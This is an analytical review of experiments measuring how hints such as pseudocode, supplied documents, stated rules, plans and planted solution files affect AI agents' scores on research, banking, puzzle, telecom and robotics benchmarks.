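With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. With the text it recovered 16% to 26%, and with the miniature paper 12% to 25%, although all three describe the same change. An evaluator who had tried only the miniature paper would have greatly underestimated o3-mini's ability to implement known improvements. The best result, 46%, came from one of the five search methods when o3-mini had all three formats. With the other four methods, it did worse with all three formats than with pseudocode alone.

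DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite pattern. With a single hint, it generally did worse than with none and never recovered more than 20%. Without a hint, R1 often left the script almost unchanged, which at least kept it working. With a hint, it seems to have attempted the complicated change and written faulty code, so this may be another case of a hint leading an agent to a harder task. With all three hint formats together, R1 recovered between 24% and 41%. Since it did much better with more explanation of the same changes, its poor results with pseudocode don't show that it was incapable of making them.

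Zhao and colleagues also tested directly for a knowledge gap. One record depends on FlexAttention, a PyTorch module released in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it in training. When the researchers gave the agents a blog post explaining the module with examples, the fraction recovered fell from 9% to 7% for R1 and from 10% to 6% for o3-mini. These differences are small and concern a single task, but they don't support the idea that the agents only needed the documentation. A knowledge gap is still possible, since the agents may have had a procedure gap as well.

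Even the agents without hints were given part of the solution, a correct script to start from. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all three hint formats but made it build each improvement on its own previous script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the correct script, it had recovered about 60% of the second speedup.

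*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) varies how much correct code the agent receives. It removes one or more functions from the code of four published studies and asks agents to fill the gaps and reproduce the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. The second rate is slightly lower than the roughly 13% (0.365 × 0.365) we would expect if the two functions were independent obstacles of equal difficulty. This may be partly because solutions to tasks with two missing functions also had to pass more tests.

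The agents could also read the paper, which describes the method in words. In tests with GPT-4o, Kim and colleagues found that access to the paper made little difference when one function was missing but mattered more as they removed more functions. An agent that has most of the program can presumably infer what a missing function should do. The value of a hint therefore depends on how much of the solution the agent already has.

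### When the agent could already write the solution

Even a complete, correct program may help only a little if the agent can read it but not run it. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) studies data analysis under a privacy restriction. The agent is not allowed to write and run its own code, so it has to answer questions about data tables with a set of 100 ready-made tools, such as ones that filter rows or calculate an average. There are 2,063 questions, and the hard ones often need more than 15 tool calls in a row.

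As a hint, the agent received a correct Python program for the question and five sample rows from the table, but it still had to get the answer with the tools. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on hard questions rose from 69.6% to 74.9%, a normalised gain of only 17%. Qwen3-Next-80B improved from 67.5% to 73.4%. K and colleagues didn't test the program and the sample rows separately, so some of the improvement may come from seeing how the table stores its values.

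Another of their results helps explain the small gain. When gpt-oss-120b was free to write its own Python, it answered 94.0% of the hard questions correctly, so for most questions it could already produce something equivalent to the hint. It had trouble carrying out calculations it understood when they required a long series of small tool calls. It ran out of turns on 15% of the hard questions and gave up on another 9%. This is some of the better evidence for a procedure gap in these benchmarks, because it doesn't rely on the hinted score alone. The comparison favours Python somewhat, since K and colleagues kept only questions on which the Python programs of at least four out of five leading models agreed.

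They also tried giving models only the tools that a known solution had used. On the hard questions known to be solvable, gpt-oss-120b scored 79.2% with the shorter list and 79.4% with all 100 tools, so choosing among the tools wasn't limiting its score. Choosing was a serious problem for xLAM-1B, a much smaller model, whose score on easy questions rose from 11.1% to 42.8% with the shorter list.

Some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault, because some questions may be impossible to solve with the tools. K and colleagues knew that every question could be solved in Python, but not whether every question could be solved with the tools. When they gave the hint to both large models, 85.1% of the hard questions were solved by at least one of them, so at least that share is solvable with the tools. gpt-oss-120b's hinted score of 74.9% is therefore between 74.9% and 88% of the highest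 achievable score, depending on how many of the other questions are solvable.

The 85.1% is probably a slight underestimate. A score of 79.4% on the solvable questions equals 67.6% of all the hard questions, but gpt-oss-120b answered 69.6% without the hint. It therefore seems that about 2% of the hard questions were solved by gpt-oss-120b without the hint but by neither model when given the solution, which could be due to chance.

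### Results from newer models

Most of these results describe models that are now more than a year old, and NanoGPT speedrunning shows how quickly such results can become outdated. In 2025, agents struggled to recover half of a speedup even when given an explanation of it. By early 2026, AI systems were setting new records. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system, the third AI system to improve the record, cut it from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level GPU code. The gain is small and differs in kind from some earlier algorithmic advances, but the system had no hint because nobody had yet found the solution.

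Edwards and colleagues originally found that the best agent succeeded in 33% of attempts without hints and 43% with them. They later added Claude Opus 4.5, which in the OpenHands harness succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts without hints (42%), 37 with the first level of hints (62%) and 30 with both levels (50%). The first level, which helps with finding things, raised the success rate by 20 points, but more than half of that gain disappeared when step-by-step instructions were added. A difference of seven attempts over 12 tasks could be chance. But the share of programs that ran didn't fall with the step-by-step instructions. It was 80% with the first level and 82% with both. The extra failures were programs that ran and gave the wrong numbers, which are harder for a researcher to notice than a crash.

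The effect of hints also differed between harnesses. In aider, which has the model write its changes in one go instead of exploring the code step by step, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 23% of attempts without hints, 13% with the first level of hints and 22% with both levels. In the other harness, the first level raised its score by 20 points.

*MatToolBench* (2026) tests agents on materials science software and databases, with and without instructions for using them, and shows that the benefit of instructions can vary between tools for the same model. On one database, GPT-5.4 solved none of the tasks without example queries and 15% with them, so it did have a knowledge gap, but it still failed most of the tasks with the examples. On OPTIMADE, whose query format is standard, instructions raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 75% to 85% but didn't change Doubao-seed-1-8's. *MatToolBench* suggests that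 the models had already learned this format in training.

The strongest current models can also fail after evaluators tell them what to do. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on measuring how well a material conducts and stores heat. The agent designs heating experiments, fits a simulator to the results and, for each property, reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In the hardest tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, so its best fit can look nearly perfect and still give the wrong answer. At their default settings, Fable's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time and Astra's 94%, but Claude Opus 5.5's only 62%.

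Fable and Astra succeeded largely by choosing experiments in which the faulty simulator is still accurate, for example by heating the sample gently. Weston and colleagues gave models this strategy as a hint. The models' scores improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but their ranges contained the true value hardly more often. The score penalises both the width of a range and the distance by which it misses, so the hinted models probably missed by less. Weston and colleagues repeated the experiment on new tasks, with a plan registered in advance, and got the same result.

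More reasoning had a much larger effect on Opus 5.5. At its highest effort settings, its score improved more than tenfold without the hint, though it used 13 to 31 times as much reasoning. It therefore already had the knowledge it needed to work around the faulty simulator. At the default setting, even when Opus correctly named the missing physics, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time, compared with 100% for Astra. The older and open-weight models gained nothing from extra effort, so failures that look the same in the default scores may need different fixes in different models.

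## Which missing piece matters most: the documents, the rule or the plan?

No single component matters most on every benchmark. Having the right documents raised one model's accuracy on a web-research benchmark from 15% to 93%, but the best agent on a banking benchmark still failed in 60% of its attempts when it had them. Stating the rule raised accuracy on one group of visual puzzles from zero to 85% but helped much less with another group. A general plan has added little, although an exact list of actions helped more. These experiments supplied one component and left the rest of the work to the agent, so a gain is easier to trace to its cause than when the hint contains most of the solution.

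### Documents: a bank and the web

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as customer-service staff at a fictional bank, with a language model playing the customer. The bank has 698 documents about its products, internal rules and software tools. An average task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agent can use some of the tools only after reading about them. To succeed, the agent has to leave the bank's database in the right state. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze the bank cards in it. The rules for those cards and their recent transactions require the agent to cancel them instead.

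The agents normally searched the documents by keyword, by similarity of meaning or with ordinary file commands. In the hinted condition, Shi and colleagues put every document the task strictly requires into the prompt. The table compares the hinted condition with each model's best search method.

| Model | Best search | Documents supplied | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 14.9 | 20% |
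| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 15.7 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 11.3 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.2% | 17.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7.2 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12.4% | 15.7% | 3.4 | 4% |

Every model improved when given the documents, but most of the failures remained. Even Opus, which did best with them, succeeded in all four attempts on only 27% of tasks. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better in both conditions.

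The agents themselves seem to have caused most of the remaining failures. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each could be completed with the supplied documents. The simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to ruin the task in only 4 of the 194 conversations that annotators read. The agents often chose the wrong combination of products, did things in the wrong order or believed a customer's claim without checking it. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and get a higher credit limit, but the bank automatically refuses limit increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. Shi and colleagues drew these examples from all conditions, so some of the agents may not have found the rule.

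Agents with no access to the bank's documents averaged about 2%, roughly what they would score by passing only the two tasks (out of 97) that check whether an agent avoids making things up. The other tasks therefore depend on the documents. But when Shi and colleagues put all 698 documents into the prompt, the best score was only about 12%. GPT-5.2, one of the two models that reached that score, scored twice as high when it had to search for the documents.

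A hint that contains only the necessary documents gives the agent information and also saves it from deciding which of the bank's hundreds of rules apply. Those documents also describe the tools for the task, which narrows down what the agent might have to do. Some of the gain attributed to the documents therefore comes from help with planning.

The gain also depends on how well a model uses what it reads. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, which allows a two-by-two comparison. The first column of this table shows the results when both versions searched by meaning with the same tool.

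| GPT-5.2 | Agent searches | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 12.4% | 15.7% |
| High reasoning | 24.7% | 32.7% |

The documents added 3.4 points without reasoning and 8.0 with it, while reasoning roughly doubled the score in both columns. The documents also added more when reasoning was on with the other three search methods. For this model, reasoning raised the score more than the documents did. But reasoning may also help the model write better searches, so the gain may not come from better execution alone.

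An agent can gain little from being given the necessary documents even if it hadn't found most of them itself. With another search tool, GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28% of the necessary documents, compared with 57% for Opus. Yet supplying all of them added 7.5 points to GPT-5.2's score and 21.4 to Opus's. GPT-5.2 presumably gained less because it also failed at later steps.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports a very different result for questions that require long web searches. The benchmark has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. According to *CORE* (2026), which uses the same collection, it mixes supporting documents with "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't answer the question. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and 93.5% when its prompt contained all the documents labelled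 as evidence. The normalised gain is 92%, compared with 21% or less at the bank.

GPT-4.1 still got 6.5% of the questions wrong with the documents. Human annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer these questions, so the failures were errors of reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83.3% with the documents, but for 50 questions the documents were too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Those 50 questions account for more than a third of its errors, and an evaluator who looked only at the score would have mistaken them for failures to understand the text.

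The two benchmarks differ in how much work is left once the agent has the documents. In BrowseComp-Plus, finding the evidence is most of the task, and the agent then only has to read it and connect a few facts. In the banking benchmark, the documents contain rules that the agent has to apply to a particular customer's accounts during a conversation. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ and keyword search is a weak baseline; an agent with a better search tool would gain less from being given the documents. But differences in search can't explain why, with the documents supplied, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 93% of the BrowseComp-Plus tasks while stronger models stayed below 40% on the banking tasks.

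### Stating the rule of a puzzle

The bank's rules are written down, whereas *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover a rule for themselves. Each of its 40 puzzles is a set of one to three black-and-white drawings with no explanation. The agent has an hour and can write and run Python programs, but it has no internet access and gets no feedback before it submits its answer. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 26.7% of the puzzles at its highest effort setting.

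For ten of the puzzles, Hong and colleagues wrote a hint that states the core rule and a control hint that describes how to represent the puzzle but leaves out the rule. In one puzzle, letters move around a ring of numbered counters. The control hint states that the counters stay in place and only the letters move. The rule hint specifies which counter goes down in each round, which letters then move and how far, and when the process stops. Neither hint gives the answer or any intermediate result.

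Three OpenAI models attempted each puzzle three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 90 attempts per condition.

| | No hint | Control hint | Rule hint | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten puzzles | 12.2% | 16.7% | 51.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Spatial (2 puzzles) | 38.9% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
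| Logic (3 puzzles) | 3.7% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Rule induction (3 puzzles) | 0% | 3.7% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Knowledge (2 puzzles) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 44.4% |

The control hint makes this one of the more convincing experiments of its kind. It added only four successful attempts to the original 11, whereas the rule hint added 35, so extra text and general guidance can't account for most of the rule hint's improvement. The control is also fairly strict, because it contains true information that might help an agent. It may have helped a little on the logic puzzles, where successes rose from one to four out of 27. The control hints are mostly shorter than the rule hints, but only by a sentence or so.

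Results differed greatly between kinds of puzzle, which the average doesn't show. In the rule-induction puzzles, agents have to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They solved almost none of these without a hint or with only the control, but with the rule they succeeded in 23 of 27 attempts. Astra and Sol must have succeeded in all 18 of their attempts and Luna in five of its nine, because Luna had only five successes across all ten puzzles with the rule hint.

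Luna therefore failed all 21 of its attempts at the other seven puzzles, even with the rule. Luna and Astra lacked the same information, but by normalised gain the hint fixed 61% of Astra's failures and 17% of Luna's. An evaluator who tested only Astra would conclude that discovering the rule was the main obstacle, while one who tested only Luna would conclude that most of the difficulty came afterwards.

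On the logic puzzles, agents still failed 21 of 27 attempts after receiving the rule. Judging from the hints, one reason may be that knowing the rule still leaves a long search for hidden values. In two of the three puzzles, each move shifts a row or column of letters by a sum of numbers that the puzzle doesn't show at the start. The rules for the rule-induction puzzles are closer to pseudocode. An agent can turn them into a short program and run it to get the result, so stating the rule removes nearly all of the difficult work.

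Hong and colleagues found that some agents had the right idea about a puzzle but ran out of time because they tried every combination of unknown values instead of using the puzzle's constraints to rule most of them out. The rule hint reduced timeouts from 51 to 29, evidently because agents did much less searching for the rule, but nearly a third of the hinted attempts still timed out.

Hong and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is discovering rules rather than carrying out multi-step plans. Their results support this well for the three rule-induction puzzles, at least for the two stronger models, but those puzzles account for 23 of the 35 successes gained by giving agents the rule. On the other seven puzzles, the rule raised the number of successful attempts from 11 to 23 out of 63, so agents still failed nearly two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for second place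 on the full set of 40 puzzles, was not tested in the hint experiment, so it's unclear whether models from other companies show the same pattern.

It is also unclear what kind of gap the rule hint reveals. An agent without the rule has a knowledge gap, but unlike the private overhead rate in the cost report, a puzzle's rule can be worked out from the drawings. Two human experts checked that this was true of every puzzle.

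Better working habits might therefore close the gap without any new information. Hong and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that agents most often submitted a rule that explained some of the examples without checking it against the others. Successful agents wrote down several possible rules and tested them against every example. The right fix for a developer may be to make the agent check its hypotheses, even though the hint that raised the score was a piece of information.

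### Plans and exact instructions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a plan helps when the agent can't do all the work itself. In its telecom tasks, an agent helps a customer whose phone has a fault. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer, played by a language model, can operate the phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, for example, the agent has to get the customer to notice and switch it off. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of attempts and o4-mini in 42%.

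Barres and colleagues then changed the tasks in three ways:

| Change | What the agent receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No customer | Control of every tool, including the phone, and a written summary of the problem | 18 points higher for GPT-4.1, 25 for o4-mini |
| Exact plan | The full sequence of tool calls for agent and customer | Higher for both models, especially o4-mini |
| Workflow manual | More detailed steps for each kind of fault | Slightly higher with or without a customer, but lower when added to the exact plan |

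Removing the customer helps to locate the problem, although it isn't a ground-truth hint. Both models solved many more faults when they could operate the phone themselves, so guiding another person seems to have been a major obstacle. The size of the effect is less certain because the agent working alone also received a ticket with a summary of the problem and the criteria for success, which may explain some of the improvement. It also avoided the simulated customer's errors, which were critical in 3 of the 50 conversations that annotators checked.

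The exact plan, by contrast, removes most of the reasoning about the fault and leaves the agent to work with the customer. Barres and colleagues suggest that o4-mini gained more because it could make better use of the plan. GPT-4.1 may instead have had more difficulty with the conversation itself, so that knowing the right steps helped it less. Its smaller gain when the customer was removed doesn't support this explanation, but removing the customer also changed the information available to the agent.

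The workflow manual is closer to what a company might give its agents. It describes the steps for each type of fault but not which fault this customer has. Its small effect suggests that general instructions were not the main thing these models lacked. Both models did worse when the exact plan came with the manual than when it came with the standard instructions, so the gains from separate hints can't necessarily be added together. Barres and colleagues think the extra document may have confused agents that already had the answer.

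The obstacle also changed with the length of the task. Agents working with a customer almost never fixed faults that required more than seven actions. Agents working alone did better, but their lead shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. So on the longest tasks, the models had trouble carrying out the repair even when they didn't have to talk anyone through it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists several models that score about 99% on the standard version without a plan, so whatever held back GPT-4.1 and o4-mini is not a general limit on language models. The old experiments may still be useful for studying the method, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* provides results for individual tasks, including those from the modified telecom tests. Researchers could use them to check whether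 the exact plan made an agent fail any tasks it had solved without it.

### Comparing several kinds of help on the same tasks

We can't rank documents, rules and plans by comparing the gains above, because the experiments used different tasks and models. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem in EarthVerse by giving the same agent different kinds of help with the same investigations of natural disasters. In a typical investigation, the agent can draw on 34 files and needs evidence from about seven sources. In a task on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, it has to find the hourly temperature record instead of a coarser summary, then use the same time window for temperature and humidity. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the wrong record makes the result wrong.

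The agent, GPT-5.5, scored 66.4 out of 100 without hints. Half of this score depends on the answer and half on the quality of the investigation. The files and the plan had the effects described earlier, but Cui and colleagues tested two other hints as well:

| Hint | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| List of relevant files | +14.7 | 5.5 to 24.7 |
| Evidence map: the role of each source and some intermediate results | +11.3 | 2.3 to 21.3 |
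| List of useful types of tool | +2.2 | −3.6 to 7.3 |
| Short general plan | −0.5 | −7.1 to 4.4 |

Both hints about evidence helped, and the other two had no clear effect. Cui and colleagues used only a small set of tasks, so the intervals are too wide to establish that the file list is really better than the evidence map. Still, the map didn't do better, even though it includes intermediate results that the agent would otherwise have to calculate. The agent took 11 steps with the map and 15 with the file list, but it processed over 50% more text with the map. Cui and colleagues point out that an agent with a summary still has to decide whether to trust it or go back to the original source.

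The agent seems to have had little trouble ignoring obviously irrelevant files. When Cui and colleagues added more of them, its score barely changed (+0.4 points), although it did more work. The file list is therefore unlikely to have helped simply by sparing the agent irrelevant material. The harder problem was choosing between records that all concerned the right event but covered different periods, areas or quantities.

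The plan had no effect in EarthVerse, while the exact plan helped in the telecom tasks, but the two hints contain very different information. The EarthVerse plan gives general steps that GPT-5.5 may already know how to take, and it doesn't identify the right records. The exact telecom plan includes every tool call, so an agent that reads it also learns what is wrong with the phone. The workflow manual is more like the EarthVerse plan, and it too had only a small effect. The result for tool lists also agrees with an earlier result from InData, where a shorter list of tools made no difference to a large model.

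In EarthVerse, the ranking of the hints depended somewhat on the type of task. On tasks about place and time, the file list raised the score from 64 to 91, while the plan lowered it to 57. On tasks that require combining several sources, the agent already scored 90 without help. The file list had almost no effect, and the other three hints all scored higher, including the plan at 95. These groups of tasks are small and overlap, so the exact ranking may be due to chance. The experiment also used only one model, so it can't show whether a weaker agent would benefit more from a plan.

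*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help across ten models. Each model controls a simulated robot doing household tasks, such as turning off any running taps. The model chooses each action, and the same rule-based program carries it out for every model, so differences in physical skill can't affect the comparison. The model then sees images of the room but isn't told whether the action worked. It succeeds only if the room ends up in the right state and the model decides to stop.

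For "perception" help, Wei and colleagues gave each model the true state of every visible object. For "verification" help, they told it whether its last action had the intended effect. For the "stopping" condition, they gave no hint and instead calculated how many finished runs would have succeeded if the model had stopped as soon as it reached the goal. The table shows the gains for six of the ten models, from the strongest to the weakest.

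| Model | Success without help | Perception (points) | Verification (points) | Stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1% | +2.1 | +6.8 | +11.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.7% | +2.6 | +8.7 | +9.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6% | +2.1 | +9.4 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5% | +2.6 | +11.5 | +10.3 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 5.8% | +3.1 | +12.4 | +9.4 |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 2.6% | +3.1 | +12.3 | +9.8 |

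Telling a model whether its last action had worked helped at least three times as much as telling it the state of everything in view, and this held for every model. This is a little strange, because the state often reveals whether the action worked. A model that has just tried to close a drawer can infer that it failed if it learns the drawer is open. The direct verdict may help more because the model doesn't have to find the relevant object and make that inference. Wei and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a ranking of the models' abilities, since the two kinds of help differ in how much information they contain and how directly it bears on the task.

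The stopping figures need even more care because they are calculated as if a model always stopped at exactly the right moment, whereas the figures for perception and verification come from real runs in which models could ignore or misuse the help. Perfect stopping would also fix only the runs in which a model reached the goal and then carried on, not those that ended too early, which make up 30% to 55% of each model's failures.

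A separate test suggests that the models weren't mainly lacking a plan. When Wei and colleagues replaced the images with black ones, Astra still carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution, compared with 70.5% with the original images. But its success rate fell from 42.1% to 6.1%. Much of the procedure follows from the instruction, but without images a model can't detect whether a tap is running or whether turning it off has worked.

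The two largest gains came from stopping and verification. Stopping came first for the three strongest models, and verification came first for the other seven. The two gains are measured differently, and the gap between them is small for several models, but it is nearly five points for Astra. Astra had less to gain from being told that something had gone wrong because it was already better at noticing. It recovered from 71% of the failures that Wei and colleagues deliberately caused, compared with 19% for RoboBrain. Perception came last for all ten models.

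## Why can a correct hint go unused or lower the score?

A correct hint helps only if the agent notices it, sees that it is relevant, understands it, applies it at the right point and then checks the result. In the cost report from the first section, an agent could fail at any of these steps and score zero. It might see the finance memo in a list of files and never open it, or open it but decide that it concerns another kind of project. It might think that "own labour" includes the subcontractors, or calculate the overhead before removing the repeated shifts. It might also trust its total because the rate came from an official memo, and so never notice the repeated shifts.

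### Solutions that agents found and ignored

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench, agents do jobs such as data processing on the command line, and in SWE-Bench Verified they fix reported problems in real software. For both benchmarks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run everyday errands with simulated apps, the solution was an extra command whose help text included the words "returns the complete solution to this task".

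The agents' instructions didn't mention the solution. In the table, an agent "used" the solution if any of its commands referred to it, even just to open the file.

| Benchmark and model | Found it | Used it | Score without solution | Score with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
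| SWE-Bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b gained 2.6 points but used the solution in only 0.5% of attempts, so the solution can explain at most half a point and the rest is probably chance. The model still failed 57% of the time with the solution available, but the scores alone don't show that it almost never looked at the solution.

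The Terminal-Bench figures are higher partly because the prompt included an instruction to investigate every file the agents found before going on. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of attempts. In a test on SWE-Bench with a different harness, a more obvious file name didn't help. The agent used the file in 8.4% of attempts when it was called SOLUTION.sh, and in 7.0% when the name included the fact that it was the solution to this specific task and an instruction to read it first.

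Agents that saw the solution but didn't use it don't appear to have suspected a trap. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning in these attempts over the three turns after it saw the solution. GLM-4.7 attributed none of the attempts to suspicion, for either model on any benchmark. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in more than 96% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention it in 50%, mentioned it without planning to look at it in 45%, and preferred its own approach in 5%. In one AppWorld run, the model listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone app.

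A model may not write down all its reasons, so this classification isn't conclusive. But in the Terminal-Bench attempts where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, it used the solution 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort, which would be odd if it were avoiding the file on purpose. The agents mostly seem not to have recognised that something they had seen was relevant.

The harness also affects whether an agent uses a hint. On SWE-Bench with the solution present, adding a file-editing tool raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 46.9% to 50.9% but cut its use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing before it has explored its environment.

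### From the file to the prompt

Engländer and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-120b could use the solutions at all by drawing its attention to them in several ways on Terminal-Bench. The last column shows the normalised gain over its 44.5% score without a solution.

| How the agent received the solution | Used it | Score | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the working folder | 37.1% | 55.9% | 21% |
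| Same file, plus a message on first seeing it to consider whether anything observed was relevant | 53.3% | 60.0% | 28% |
| Text inserted into the agent's own first thought | n/a | 61.7% | 31% |
| Text in the task prompt | n/a | 76.3% | 57% |
| Instruction to find the file and run it | 95.0% | 81.7% | 67% |

The solution was the same each time, but the normalised gain ranged from 21% to 67%. Most of the failures that remained when the solution was only a file in the folder are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent could carry it out. When told to run the file, the agent used it in 95% of attempts and passed in 81.7%, so in at least 13% of attempts it used a complete solution and still failed, through inability or some other obstacle.

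Leaving a hint in a file tests whether the agent finds it and recognises its value, as well as whether it can do the work. This is sensible if the agent will have to find documents for itself in real use, but it is a poor way to diagnose a procedure gap unless the evaluator also records whether the agent opened the file and repeats the test with the hint in the prompt. The task's wording can also give the agent a reason to look for the hint. Tian, Li and colleagues' instructions mentioned an in-house specification, whereas nothing led Engländer's agents to expect a ready-made solution.

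Putting the hint in the prompt has an effect separate from the hint's content, because it signals to the agent that the text is important. This may be why the solution helped more in the task prompt than in the agent's own first thought.

A hint that takes work to extract may even lower the score. When Engländer and colleagues encrypted the solution and left a decryption guide beside it, gpt-oss-120b scored 37.9%, below its score with no solution. They don't explain the drop, but the agent may have spent its effort on the decryption. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing the hints available to them.

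### Hints that agents open and misuse

An agent can fail to open a document, or open it and fail to follow it. *Skill-Use* (2026) describes a test in which agents see only each skill's name and a short description and have to open the full instructions themselves. The best of the 16 combinations of model and harness scored 0.613 on a measure that gives credit for carrying out a skill only if the agent opened it. Failures to open the right skill and failures to follow it were independent, and the ranking of the models changed with the harness.

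An agent can also misjudge relevance by following instructions that don't apply. In *STRATA* (2026), an agent in a simulated science laboratory had to find a living thing. It retrieved a procedure from its memory of earlier work, but the procedure was for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100, while an agent without the memory solved the task. Although that procedure was wrong for the task, a correct hint that covers several cases carries the same risk if the agent follows the part meant for another case.

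A model may also misunderstand a correct hint. *SkVM* (2026) gives the example of a skill for making slides that recommends a JavaScript library. Without the skill, a small model called devstral-small used a Python library and scored 95. The skill's writers assumed that a model could tell a library, which a program has to load, from a command, which the model can run directly. Leading models can do this, but weaker ones can't. The advice is correct and devstral-small can make slides, but it can't make them in the recommended way.

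An agent may also understand a step but take it too early. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, studied this at 165 points in simulated household tasks. At each point they picked an action that suited the overall task but was impossible at that moment, such as opening a microwave the agent hadn't reached. They then varied how often the instructions mentioned the object, from zero to eight times, while keeping the word count and the situation the same. The more often the instructions mentioned the object, the more Qwen3.5-9B favoured the impossible action.

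Replacing the repeated word with a neutral one greatly reduced this preference, while replacing an unrelated word that appeared equally often made little difference, so repeating that particular word caused the shift. The effect was much weaker when Yang and colleagues supplied the same instructions as an image, although the model could still tell which object the instructions mentioned most.

In that experiment, the model only rated a fixed set of actions. In another, it chose freely, and the repeated word belonged to a competing action, one that was possible but differed from the next step in a known successful run. Going from zero to eight mentions made the model choose the competing action about 7 percentage points more often. With four mentions, runs that began with the competing action succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 41% for runs that began with the step from the successful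 run. With no mentions, the difference was only two points.

The bias is small next to the benefit of having instructions at all, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on the household tasks from 59% to 78%. But the model did worse with instructions on some tasks, such as examining an object under a lamp, where it solved 15 of 18 without them and 11 of 18 with them. Yang and colleagues don't show that repetition caused this drop, and with 18 tasks it could be chance.

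### When a hint stops an agent from checking

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, wrote hints based on how models failed at questions about company databases. On Q501, which asks for a single number, models often guessed column names or the values in the columns. In the hinted version, Roig told them to examine the schema (the list of tables and columns) first and gave one obscure column a clearer name. The average score rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30.

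Q502 is harder because it asks for six facts about the same kind of database. Its hinted version, Q602, has the same two changes and a note that the answer is 0 if a requested company's data is missing. The average score across all models rose only from 5.8 to 7.3 out of 30, and the best model scored lower. Each percentage in the table comes from 240 attempts.

| Model | Q502 (no hint) | Q602 (hint) | Change (points) |
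|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct, compressed version | 75.4% | 71.7% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct, first test | 71.7% | 56.2% | −15.4 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct, second test | 67.9% | 58.8% | −9.2 |
| Original Qwen3 235B | 45.8% | 55.0% | +9.2 |

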